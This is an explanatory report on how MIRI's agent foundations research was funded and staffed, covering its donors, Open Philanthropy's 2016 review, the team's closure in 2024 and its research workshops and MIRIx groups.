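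Several of MIRI's donors made money in cryptocurrency, so even those who had never met could lose it for the same reason. The anonymous investor and Buterin, who gave 70% of MIRI's contributions in 2021–2024, both gave tokens whose value depended on Ethereum. McCaleb and two other anonymous donors also made money in cryptocurrency. MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have reduced donations to its fundraiser that winter.

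### How much of the money went to agent foundations

Most of these donors gave to MIRI as a whole rather than to agent foundations specifically. Open Philanthropy's 2016 and 2017 grants were for general support, and the only announced limits on the anonymous gift were on when MIRI could spend it. MIRI's leaders decided how much went to the agent foundations team. The donors could have stopped giving, but there is no sign that they chose between MIRI's research programmes.

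Agent foundations was MIRI's only research programme until the middle of 2016. MIRI spent $5.1 million from 2013 to 2016. Subtracting about a fifth of its 2016 spending, to account for the months when it devoted half its research time to machine learning, leaves $4.7 million. This is the most MIRI could have spent on agent foundations research, since it includes the cost of running the office, raising money and telling the public about AI risk.

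After 2017, donors who hoped to support theorems about decision theory were also paying for other work at MIRI. For example, MIRI paid Edward Kmett, a Haskell developer who joined in 2018, $1.65 million over four years. That included $599,902 in 2021, which was 9% of MIRI's spending that year. As far as outsiders can tell, his work was part of the 2017 research push.

MIRI has never published what it spent on agent foundations. A rough estimate is the number of agent foundations researchers on its staff, times average pay, times the seven and a half years from the start of 2017 to June 2024, times 1.7 to include costs other than pay. MIRI's total spending in 2017–2024 was 1.7 times what it spent on pay.

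| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Average pay | $100,000 | $130,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost over 7.5 years | $3.8 million | $8.3 million | $19.1 million |
| Share of MIRI's spending | 9% | 20% | 46% |

The researcher numbers come from the year-by-year count of MIRI's staff. The pay figures are based on tax filings, in which a charity has to name its five best-paid employees, apart from its officers, if they earn more than $100,000. For 2018 MIRI named only Kmett and the engineer Nick Tarleton, so none of its theorists earned more than $100,000. For 2022 the fifth name was Evan Hubinger, at $149,922, and neither Scott Garrabrant nor Abram Demski was among the five. An average of $150,000 over the whole period is therefore a generous estimate.

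MIRI probably spent between a tenth and a little under half of its money on agent foundations in these years. The middle column is only a guess, but the high one assumes ten people worked on the subject continuously, and most of the evidence suggests fewer. Even the high estimate, $19.1 million, is less than the two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 combined.

MIRI's accounts divide spending into research and outreach but don't show how much went to agent foundations. Spending on research fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $3.2 million in 2024 and, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, to $1.8 million in 2025. Spending on outreach rose from $0.9 million to $3.8 million over the same two years. MIRI's tax return for 2024 describes its research only as work on AI governance, such as how countries could verify an agreement about AI development. It doesn't mention the agent foundations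 team, which worked there for the first half of that year.

MIRI's accounts could mislead readers in the other direction, because a note in the reports for both 2024 and 2025 describes its work as "study of the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". The wording seems to be left over from the years when it was accurate.

### Who has paid since June 2024

MIRI closed the team although it had enough money to keep it for years, even at the high estimate of what the team cost. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $15.2 million, about two and a third times what it had spent that year. MIRI's donors had given it enough to keep going after they lost interest, but this didn't protect the researchers when MIRI's leaders lost interest first.

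MIRI may in effect have been the first funder of its former team's independent work, through severance pay. Garrabrant and Demski left in June 2024, but according to ProPublica, MIRI paid them more that year than most employees who stayed. Garrabrant received $296,735 in salary and $222,834 in other compensation, and Demski received $169,915 in salary and $132,111 in other compensation. Nearly everyone else on ProPublica's list received less than $30,000 in other compensation. Severance pay would explain the difference, though it isn't the only possible explanation.

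The break with MIRI was not quite complete either. At the end of 2025 MIRI held $192,911 that donors had set aside for an "Eisenstat Research Program", presumably named after Sam Eisenstat. MIRI had no such balance a year earlier, and it received $354,269 in restricted donations during 2025, so donors must have given the programme between $192,911 and $354,269 that year. That would pay one researcher for perhaps one to three years. The arrangement looks much like one that MIRI's leaders considered for the whole team in 2024 and rejected. The accounts don't give the subject of the research, so it may have moved away from agent foundations.

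The rest of the field has no financial records comparable to MIRI's long series of tax filings and audits. Independent researchers don't publish accounts, and AFFINE, the network meant to house MIRI's former team, raised little. Universities support some of the work in the broad count, including that of Vincent Conitzer's group, but a professor's salary also pays for teaching and research on other subjects.

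Funding the 9 to 18 people in the narrow count for 2025 would cost roughly $0.9 million to $4.6 million a year. The low figure is for nine people at $100,000 each with no overheads, and the high figure is for 18 people at $150,000 each with overheads as high as MIRI's. The low figure seems more realistic, because people who work from home have few overheads and some independent researchers accept less than they could earn at an institute. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2025, nearly all of it on things other than agent foundations.

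MIRI's own funding is no less concentrated than before. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million to its fundraiser in December 2025, and SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave his $10 million. These gifts total $16.3 million. Moskovitz gave 61% of that, the two largest sources together gave 79%, and the three largest gave 89%.

But MIRI now spends its money mainly on policy and communications, so this concentration is no longer good evidence of how agent foundations is funded. Control over the field's funding did not simply pass from one group of rich donors to another. MIRI kept the reserves these donors had built up and its relationships with them, so the researchers who left had to start raising money again without either.

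They are safer in one respect, since no single organization can now end most of the field's jobs in a day. It is much less certain that they depend on fewer funders' decisions than they did at MIRI. A single funder can easily become dominant in a field this small. If only nine people work on agent foundations, a fund that pays three of them supplies about a third of the money, and could do so for as little as $300,000 a year.

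## Whether money or people limited the number of researchers

So few donors paid for agent foundations that it is natural to blame them for its size. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, offers the best case for doing so. The argument has four premises:

1. MIRI could have hired more researchers.
2. It didn't have enough money to hire them.
3. Open Philanthropy refused to provide the money because of its view of the research.
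4. Nobody else would pay.

If all four premises were true, a few people at one foundation would have decided how large the field could be. Open Philanthropy has confirmed the third. The first two are plausible for 2016 but uncertain, and the fourth stopped being true in 2017.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy thought that few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's research, so it organized an unusually thorough review. It asked MIRI for notable results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. Four were about logical uncertainty: a draft by Vanessa Kosoy, two papers led by Scott Garrabrant, and logical induction, which was still unpublished. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how proof-checking software can reason about software like itself.

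Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Two outside reviewers read each paper on logical uncertainty, but only one read Fallenstein and Kumar's, because few people had the right background. These assignments account for only seven of the eight reviewers. No outside reviewer saw the work on logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, reviewed it after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The advisors and three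 Open Philanthropy staff members then spent a day discussing their impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. They were less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisors thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if someone pursued it well. But there was a strong consensus that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's large neural networks, produced world-changing AI within 20 years.

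Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception, and opinions of Kosoy's draft varied widely. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisors thought a supervised student would be much more productive.

This was a harsh comparison for a research team, but it covered only part of the team's work. Soares later said that MIRI had put out ten papers related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Open Philanthropy had asked for a sample that favoured newer staff, and it chose not to review a paper on reflective oracles that Soares considered one of MIRI's most important results. Favouring newer staff still made sense, because Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to pay for more researchers, and the work of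 recent recruits was the best available evidence of what future ones would do.

### Whether the reviewers missed something

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time to discuss the work enough with its staff. Soares put the chance that outside reviewers would think Garrabrant's two papers were good on their own at 8% for one and 20% for the other. He agreed that the results were easy, and said that one of the proofs had taken less than a week. He thought the achievement was noticing that the two papers took natural approaches to logical uncertainty that were hard to reconcile. That insight led to logical induction, which MIRI (2016) cited as a reason to rate the papers more highly than the reviewers had.

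The prediction came true, but it is weak evidence for MIRI, since a group doing poor research could have made the same one. Dewey's doubts are also harder to explain away than the outside reviewers', because he had worked with MIRI before and spent far longer on the agenda. Soares was surprised by how much he and Dewey disagreed, and blamed his own explanations. Dewey had written up his understanding halfway through the review, and Soares found many misunderstandings in it.

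A reader named Gregory replied that this defence made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. Gregory lost, and Shulman directed the money to MIRI.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It gave two main reasons. It had made several other AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement, and a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively. Based on its advisors' views, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

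This is good evidence that a few people's judgements mattered. One enthusiastic reviewer helped to turn a $500,000 grant into one of $1.25 million a year, although most of the advisors' doubts remained. The original refusal also lasted only a short time.

### What the refusal cost

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, mainly because of its "strong reservations" about agent foundations. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because it thought its assessment might be wrong and because MIRI had drawn attention to AI alignment early and had inspired useful people. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

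The larger grant would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. The $1.5 million works out to $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher a year, which would have paid for such things as offices and support staff as well as salaries.

MIRI's own plan was cheaper per person. Soares told Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million a year would pay for 9 core researchers and 4 to 8 supporting ones, along with operations, fundraising and security. That is about $231,000 to $235,000 per researcher, assuming the low budget was for 13 researchers and the high one for 17. The difference may be money for reserves, since MIRI wanted two years' spending in the bank before it stopped spending extra time on fundraising.

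The refused grant would have been worth $3 million over two years. MIRI instead received $500,000 in the first year and $1.25 million in the second, including the first instalment of the new grant. The $1.25 million shortfall would have paid for 3.3 to 5 years of one researcher's work at Open Philanthropy's implied cost. MIRI planned to spend half its research time on machine learning, so agent foundations may have lost only about two years of one person's work. That is noticeable in a team of four to six, but it can't explain why the field was still small several years later.

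The review may also have discouraged other donors. MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser had a basic target of $750,000 but raised only $589,248, from 251 donors. Donations in November and December made up the shortfall by 22 December. Near the end of October, Soares estimated that MIRI had received about $1.02 million that year from sources other than Open Philanthropy. MIRI had expected $1.6–2 million from these sources over the whole year. The later donations it reported bring the total to about $1.4 million. Unless another $200,000 arrived at the very end of December, some of Open Philanthropy's grant only replaced money that MIRI had expected from others.

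Soares worried that donors were leaving it to Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or were taking Open Philanthropy's decision as a signal to give less. Gregory thought the mixed review might have made enthusiastic donors more cautious. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither had evidence of what the donors were thinking. MIRI had already announced that some regular donors were giving less that year, and it had skipped its usual winter fundraiser.

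### Whether MIRI could have hired more people in 2016

MIRI had seven technical researchers in the autumn of 2016 and eventually wanted 13 to 17. After the fundraiser, it still described itself as "fairly funding-constrained".

But MIRI also expected to spend slightly less than its 2016 budget because it had taken on fewer researchers than planned. It ended up spending $1.73 million instead of $1.83 million. At the time of the review it had reserves of $2.4–2.6 million, more than a year's spending. It could have paid for at least one more researcher from those reserves, although a careful director might not want to offer someone a long-term job funded from savings.

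The timing of MIRI's next hires also suggests that a shortage of money mattered less. MIRI's biggest known expansion in agent foundations was the four full-time researchers it announced in summer 2017, including Demski and Eisenstat. All four had joined or agreed to join before Open Philanthropy awarded the larger grant, though MIRI had been told there was a strong chance of some renewal.

### Where the later money went

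If money had been the main limit, the number of agent foundations researchers should have risen sharply once MIRI had more money. The table compares MIRI's spending with its staff. The last column comes from the same ranges as the year-by-year count.

| Year | MIRI's spending | All research staff | Agent foundations staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.7 million | 7 | 4–6 |
| 2018 | $3.5 million | 13–14 | 4–9 |
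| 2020 | $7.7 million | 20 | 2–10 |

Spending rose about four and a half times between 2016 and 2020. If the number of people working on agent foundations had grown at the same rate, it would have reached between 18 and 27, but the highest estimate is 10. The estimated ranges are wide enough to allow for some growth, but not for growth close to proportional to spending.

MIRI (2018) said it had used the unexpected money from 2017 to raise the salaries of some staff who had previously asked for little, pay more for senior recruits such as the programmer Edward Kmett, run a larger summer internship, and look for better offices. It also ran eight workshops that year for computer scientists interested in AI risk. MIRI was recruiting for agent foundations too, but "at a much slower pace".

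The recruits fit this description. MIRI (2018) announced two new researchers that summer, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, both former software engineers. Kmett followed in November. MIRI (2019) named the engineer Jeremy Schlatter, Evan Hubinger, Rafe Kennedy and Seraphina Nix. Kennedy had studied physics and philosophy and worked at a data science company, and Nix was a mathematics student who had done research on deep learning. MIRI didn't present any of the seven as a recruit to agent foundations, though Kennedy and Nix could have contributed to it.

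In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would put any money beyond its $3–4 million target into prizes for open technical questions, which might have supported theorists outside MIRI. It said it would like $5 million for the prizes. Its spending passed $3 million in 2018, but it did not list prizes among its uses for the extra money.

### Candidates, standards and priorities

The simplest explanation is that a shortage of suitable people limited the number of researchers. In December 2017 MIRI said it could expand quickly "if we can find suitable hires" and offered excellent applicants whatever salary they needed. An employer short of money doesn't usually make such an offer. The research required mathematicians who could choose their own problems in a subject that no university taught, and many people with that ability could have had secure academic careers instead.

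However, the number of suitable candidates depended on MIRI's standards. MIRI generally hired agent foundations researchers it already knew through forums, visits, local groups and summer programmes. It had also required them to share its research taste very closely. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI relaxed this requirement somewhat for the new research, where its staff thought they had a better sense of which directions were promising. An engineer could contribute there without deciding what was worth studying.

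It is hard to tell how much of the shortage of researchers came from MIRI's hiring standards, because MIRI didn't publish a list of the people it rejected. Some evidence suggests that enough people were interested. In 2018 more than 170 people applied for 30 places on a summer fellowship that MIRI helped to run, up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before, and MIRI called the pool "extremely strong". But applying for a summer programme is a much smaller commitment than taking a research job, and a strong student may still need years of training.

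MIRI's hiring standards mattered more than an ordinary employer's would, because a theorist it turned down had almost nowhere else to apply. A second institute with as much money and a different idea of good research taste might have hired some of the theorists MIRI rejected. Donors could have funded one, so the concentration of money at MIRI may have limited the number of researchers even when MIRI had plenty.

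Over time, MIRI's change of priorities did more to limit the number of agent foundations researchers. MIRI began its 2017 research push partly because the new research could use many more people, so the difficulty of finding theorists helped cause the change. The extra money then made it easier to recruit engineers. Spending on workshops and internships can produce candidates after a year or two, but MIRI mostly used its workshops to find people for the new research. With other priorities, it could have spent the same money on training theorists.

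After 2020 MIRI was no longer trying to expand its agent foundations team, which is enough to explain the lack of growth without a shortage of money or candidates. MIRI still spent at least $5.4 million a year through 2023.

Money probably limited hiring somewhat in 2016 and early 2017, when a few more people might have joined with more funding. From late 2017, the main limits were probably the small number of people who met MIRI's standards and MIRI's growing preference for other work. Donors' opinions of agent foundations had less effect in those years than the opinions of MIRI's own leaders.

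### Demski's search for funding

For the researchers who left MIRI in June 2024, the constraint became money rather than people. They were available and already trained but no longer had MIRI's funding. MIRI still had enough in reserve for about two years of its new plans.

Demski applied that summer to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. According to *Understanding Trust*, his proposal on the charitable funding website Manifund, SFF gave him $10,000 before its full decision and then turned him down. The Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer when he drafted the proposal, which he had meant to post in December. Small donors were giving him about $2,000 a month through Patreon.

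He was asking for $144,000 a year. He thought he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and asked for 60% of that, or $124,800 for full-time work, plus $19,200 for health insurance for himself and one dependant. The total is 38% to 58% of the cost per researcher implied by Open Philanthropy's 2016 figures. He thought he could manage on $100,000 with some compromises, and Patreon alone would have provided about a quarter of that lower amount.

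A private donor offered the researcher about $100,000 before he posted the proposal. They then spent about six months and some lawyers' fees working out how to transfer the money, and finally used Manifund. An institute would have handled this for him, so the delay was a disadvantage of working independently that salary comparisons don't show.

Money limited Demski's work in the second half of 2024, but he stayed in the field. In August he wrote that he was mostly taking a break from worrying about funding to think about research. A count of researchers would have shown no change, although MIRI's decision process and then his applications had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

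His funding was much more secure by January 2026. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he reported that grants and donations had paid for his work in 2025 and would cover 2026, and that he was raising money for 2027. He had also published two papers on trust between agents. In 2026 MATS, an AI safety training programme, listed him in its mentor profile *Abram Demski* as a research scientist at AFFINE, the network that supporters of his former team had set up.

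### Money for other independent researchers

Several other people and small groups also found support in 2025. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists these recommended grants:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| AFFINE, two projects | $244,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group | $140,000 |
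| **Total** | **$1,179,000** |

The fund also recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions and belongs in the broad count, and $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell. Half of Eisenstat's grant, about $297,000, was to go through MIRI, and that amount is consistent with the restricted donations in MIRI's accounts for the year.

At $144,000 a year each, the figure for Demski, the total in the table would pay about eight people for a year, and the field probably had 9 to 18 people. This suggests that money was no longer desperately short for the best-known researchers. But half of the total was for one programme, and the table lists recommendations, some of which might not become grants.

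They also all depended on one funder, Jaan Tallinn, advised by 12 evaluators. Two of the six evaluators in the main group were Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, whose institute, MIRI, had ended its agent foundations team a year earlier. The fund doesn't publish each evaluator's opinion, so they may have argued for or against these grants. The field still relied on the judgement of a few people after it left MIRI.

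Money for AI safety in general was not scarce, but agent foundations researchers lacked a funder who was confident in their particular approach. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical research, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. The $1,179,000 in the table is about 3% of $40 million. Open Philanthropy chose the research areas with its technical advisors, so the offer helped agent foundations researchers only if they could fit their work into one of those areas.

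Some researchers had lost that confidence too. Demski wrote in a Manifund proposal that he knew of nobody else from the old team who was still working on tiling agents, though he planned to take on students who would. He thought this was partly because people expected advanced AI to arrive before such slow research could matter. More money wouldn't bring back someone who had left for that reason.

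The effect on newcomers is much less clear. Demski had more than a decade of work, 19 papers and a large readership when he asked for money, and he still needed about six months to find a major donor. A new graduate interested in logical uncertainty would have none of these advantages. Lists of grants include only successful applicants, so they can't show how many beginners asked for a first year's salary, didn't get it and went to work on something else.

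## Research workshops and MIRIx groups as ways into the field

In 2014 a beginner could get paid to work on agent foundations without finding a donor, because MIRI was hiring researchers. When it announced two new hires that March, it told anyone else who wanted a job to apply for a research workshop. Ten of the researchers MIRI hired between 2014 and 2017 had attended a workshop before joining. These ten include everyone known to have done agent foundations research on MIRI's staff, except Yudkowsky. But most workshop attendees never worked in the field. Of the 69 people who attended the early workshops, between three and seven became lasting researchers.

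### How a workshop ran

MIRI held its first research workshop in November 2012 as an experiment, with four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. In a week they found a partial way around a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which says, roughly, that a consistent formal language can't define its own truth. Encouraged by this, MIRI held five more workshops in 2013.

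Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the workshops were meant to find people to hire, show MIRI's problems to more researchers, and make progress on those problems. Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials, and the participants then worked on the problems. In September, for example, they looked for well-posed questions in decision theory, extended Patrick LaVictoire's work on programs that cooperate with each other, and invented new puzzles similar to Newcomb's problem.

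Writing up the results usually took much longer than finding them. Participants in the December workshop set aside time during and just after it to write while the ideas were fresh, according to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. They produced seven short reports.

MIRI invited people it already knew and also took applications. In its announcement of the September workshop, MIRI (2013) asked for "a strong mathematics background". It encouraged people to apply even if they couldn't come that week, so that it could tell them about later workshops before advertising them. It received 227 serious applications between June and December 2013. By the end of the year it had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

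Thirty-five researchers, including Yudkowsky, took part in the workshops in 2013, and seven more people came only for the first day of one. Fifteen of the 35 had a doctorate, but only three were professors, and almost all were under 30. First-time participants gave a median answer of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how happy they were to have come.

Muehlhauser was less satisfied. The workshops had produced job candidates and some new results, but participants had done less work on the problems after going home than he had hoped. He wanted more experienced participants, who would know the related literature and how to write for journals. He also reported that leading researchers often found MIRI's problems too informal or unclear to be worth the effort.

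His other explanation, which is harder to act on, was that people made more progress when they saw the work as AI safety research than when they saw it as interesting mathematics. If he was right, a workshop that uses good puzzles to attract mathematicians may bring in many who enjoy the week and then return to their own mathematics.

### Twenty-seven workshops

The table is based on the participant lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops*. It counts people once for every workshop they attended, and it includes MIRI's own staff.

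| Year | Workshops | Type | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | Logic, probability and reflection | 4 |
| 2013 | 5 | Logic, probability and reflection | 55 |
| 2014 | 1 | Logic, probability and reflection | 9 |
| 2015 | 6 | Introductory | 64 |
| 2016 | 10 | 4 in a colloquium series, 3 on machine learning, 2 on logic, probability and reflection, 1 on type theory | 133 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 introducing agent foundations, 1 on machine learning, 1 comparing MIRI's approach with Christiano's | 38 |
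| 2018 | 1 | For research interns | 13 |

Attendance figures overstate how much time people gave. The April 2013 workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, but only five stayed throughout.

MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, for people who had attended before. Muehlhauser explained in *One medical expansion of MIRI* that this meant nobody would have to bring newcomers up to date. MIRI held no others because it wanted its researchers to write up existing results and spend more time on recruiting. Muehlhauser later admitted that the research programme had grown less than he had planned, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting projects.

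The introductory workshops of 2015 were MIRI's main attempt to loosen what its *An Astounding Year* (2015) calls a "talent bottleneck". Each of the six workshops lasted three days and covered one topic from MIRI's agenda. Three were about decision theory, two about logical uncertainty, and one about how an agent can trust a smarter successor.

These workshops took up a lot of MIRI's time. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire, who had been its whole research team that spring, are listed for all six. Forty outsiders attended one workshop each. MIRI therefore spent 72 days of its researchers' time, or nearly two days per outsider, not counting preparation.

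The number of workshops peaked in 2016, but it is a poor measure of recruitment to agent foundations that year. More than half of the year's attendance was at the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, where academics and MIRI's researchers discussed topics such as making AI systems transparent and specifying human preferences. Attendees liked the series but wanted more structure, according to an assessment by MIRI that the Future of Humanity Institute republished. Three more workshops were for people with a background in machine learning, the subject of MIRI's new second agenda.

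After 2015 MIRI held only one workshop to introduce newcomers to agent foundations, over a weekend in March 2017. The 11 participants included two of MIRI's staff and Sam Eisenstat, who was about to join them. Only one of the other eight went on to work in the field, though that is still a good rate. He was Alex Appel, then at the University of Nevada, who became a MIRI intern and contractor and was still publishing on the subject with Vanessa Kosoy in 2020.

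### Whom MIRI hired afterwards

The table shows when each researcher first appears on a workshop list and how long they are known to have worked on agent foundations after joining MIRI's staff.

| Researcher | First listed workshop | Joined the staff | Time in the area after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013 | April 2014 | At least 2½ years |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | April 2014 | 14 months, then executive director |
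| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | March 2015 | At most 2 years and 4 months, partly on machine learning |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | August 2015 | About a year, then machine learning |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | September 2015 | Less than 2 years before going on leave |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | December 2015 | 8½ years |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | April 2017 | At least a year, and probably 8 or more |
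| Marcello Herreshoff | November 2012 | April 2017 | Unknown |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | 2017 | At least 8 years |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | August 2016 | June 2017 | At least until 2018 |

Soares went from workshop to job offer the fastest. He was working at Google when he attended in December 2013, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards, as he recalled in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*. Herreshoff took the longest, attending the first workshop more than four years before MIRI (2017) announced him as a research fellow.

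Leaving out Benson-Tilsen, whose earlier history with the workshops is unclear, the median gap between first workshop and job was 23 months. At most three of the nine were hired within a year of their first workshop. The delay was partly because Demski wanted to finish his doctorate and partly because MIRI hired no new research staff between April 2014 and March 2015.

The April 2013 workshop was by far the most productive for recruiting. MIRI had designed it partly to learn which researchers were most likely to contribute later, and it eventually hired five of the 11 attendees other than Yudkowsky: Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Herreshoff. Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Dewey also attended, and three years later all three helped to judge MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, which decided against the larger grant it had been considering. Some attendees left the workshop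 unconvinced that MIRI was working on the right problems.

The first introductory workshop, in May 2015, had only five outsiders, and MIRI later hired two of them, Garrabrant and Eisenstat. At the workshop, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. He suggested that the lengths of certain proofs could help to determine this. Eisenstat disproved the conjecture and then a revised version of it. The other five introductory workshops brought in 30 new people, and MIRI hired none of them for its research staff, though Kosoy became a paid associate.

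MIRI may have given these workshops slightly too much credit. Malo Bourgon wrote that the events of summer 2015, which also included a summer fellowship, "directly resulted" in job offers to Garrabrant and Bárász. But MIRI already knew them both, since Bárász had been at the first workshop in 2012 and Garrabrant had visited MIRI in 2014. The summer may have settled MIRI's opinion of them.

A lack of money doesn't explain why there were so few hires that year. Soares told donors in July that $250,000 would be enough to hire one to three more researchers, including the most promising people from the summer's events. The fundraiser brought in about $632,000. Taylor and Critch joined soon afterwards, but both had first attended a workshop in 2013. Of the people who first attended a workshop that summer, only Garrabrant joined the research staff within a year.

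### What share of participants stayed

Besides Yudkowsky, 69 people attended at least one of the 13 workshops between November 2012 and August 2015. The count ends there because many of the later workshops were about machine learning and MIRI doesn't name the participants in the colloquium series. MIRI hired nine of the 69 (13%) for its research staff.

Fewer of them became lasting researchers, meaning that agent foundations was still their main work three years after they entered the field. Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy clearly qualify if the three years start with their first paid position, and these three alone give a yield of 4%. Eisenstat probably qualifies too, since he published on the subject in 2018 and donors were funding a research programme in his name in 2025. The evidence is too thin to decide about Fallenstein, Herreshoff or Stuart Armstrong, who was a part-time associate for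 years. Including Eisenstat and these three would give seven lasting researchers and a yield of 10%.

Counting the three years from the first workshop raises the yield to between 10% and 13%. LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch would then qualify, because they were on MIRI's staff in April 2016, before it launched its machine learning agenda. But this seems too generous, because all three had spent about two of the three years studying or working elsewhere. They had also stopped working for MIRI by July 2017, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, although Critch was officially on leave.

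The two series of workshops had different results:

| First attended | People | Joined MIRI's research staff | Lasting researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, probability and reflection, 2012–2014 | 34 | 7 (21%) | 1–4 (3–12%) |
| Introductory, 2015 | 35 | 2 (6%) | 2–3 (6–9%) |

The earlier series led to many more jobs, perhaps because MIRI had a team to build and the series gave participants longer to prove themselves. But the introductory workshops produced about as many long-term researchers, although they were less than half as long. One or two people could reverse this comparison, so it is a weak basis for designing a programme. Still, it suggests that the number of people hired is a poor proxy for the number who stay.

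These yields could be too low, since some participants may have spent most of their time on decision theory without a paid position. Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev are the most likely examples, but they were already working on it through a mailing list that grew out of a 2010 MIRI workshop, so the later workshops can hardly have brought them in. Demski had also published on logical uncertainty before his first listed workshop, so he might well have stayed in the field without one.

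At least four of the 69 are better known for other AI safety research. Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded ARC, Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI, Victoria Krakovna joined DeepMind's safety researchers, and Owain Evans studies the behaviour of language models. A donor who cared about AI safety in general would therefore have reason to rate the workshops more highly than a donor who wanted more research on agent foundations.

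### How MIRIx worked

MIRI could not invite everyone to its workshops in Berkeley. Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a few friends wanted to run similar ones. They used a name like "mini MIRI workshops" until MIRI objected that the name made MIRI sound like the organizer. MIRI suggested "MIRIx", after TEDx, the independently run versions of the TED conferences.

MIRI started the MIRIx programme in 2014. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers could apply to start a group wherever they lived, and MIRI would reimburse their expenses. MIRI said it paid for the groups because it wanted more people to think about AI safety problems and hoped to find people to invite to its main workshops or hire.

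The requirements were light. A group could meet to read MIRI's papers, write on a whiteboard and go out for dinner, or it could spend several days on a research problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting or arranged a video call. *MIRIxUW workshop report* describes a session at the University of Waterloo in Canada that was probably typical. Four people discussed three papers about logical uncertainty and decision theory, and spent most of their time on one by Christiano, talking about whatever they found interesting or confusing.

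By early 2015 MIRI counted 14 active groups and about 85 people who had attended at least one event, or about six people per group. It sponsored 36 events that year. If the number of groups stayed the same, each held two or three sponsored events on average, though some may also have met at their own expense. Two or three meetings a year are enough for people to find out whether they like the subject, but far too few for them to learn it.

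MIRI used the MIRIx groups to look for talent. It invited promising members to the introductory workshops of 2015, and it began paying especially productive members to do research part-time from home. It also hired one member, James Cook, on contract to help run the programme.

As far as the record shows, Los Angeles had the most successful MIRIx group. Evan Lloyd represented it at a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence (MIRI, 2016), where he presented a paper he had written with Garrabrant, Demski, Siddharth Bhaskar and two others. The paper gives an algorithm for estimating how likely a mathematical claim is to be true when its truth looks random. One test is to estimate the chance that a number too large to calculate begins with a 1, which is about 30% for many sequences of numbers.

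All four named authors attended MIRI's introductory workshops in 2015, and MIRI later hired Garrabrant and Demski. MIRI hoped the programme would lead to this, but these people started the first group on their own initiative before the programme existed. It would be a mistake to expect a group that formed because MIRI offered to pay for snacks to have the same results.

### What happened to the organizers

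No public list of MIRIx members exists, but MIRI named the contacts for each group. Its last list has 18 contacts for 15 groups, from Kagoshima in Japan to Vancouver. The contacts are a small sample, but their later work gives some idea of what the most committed participants went on to do.

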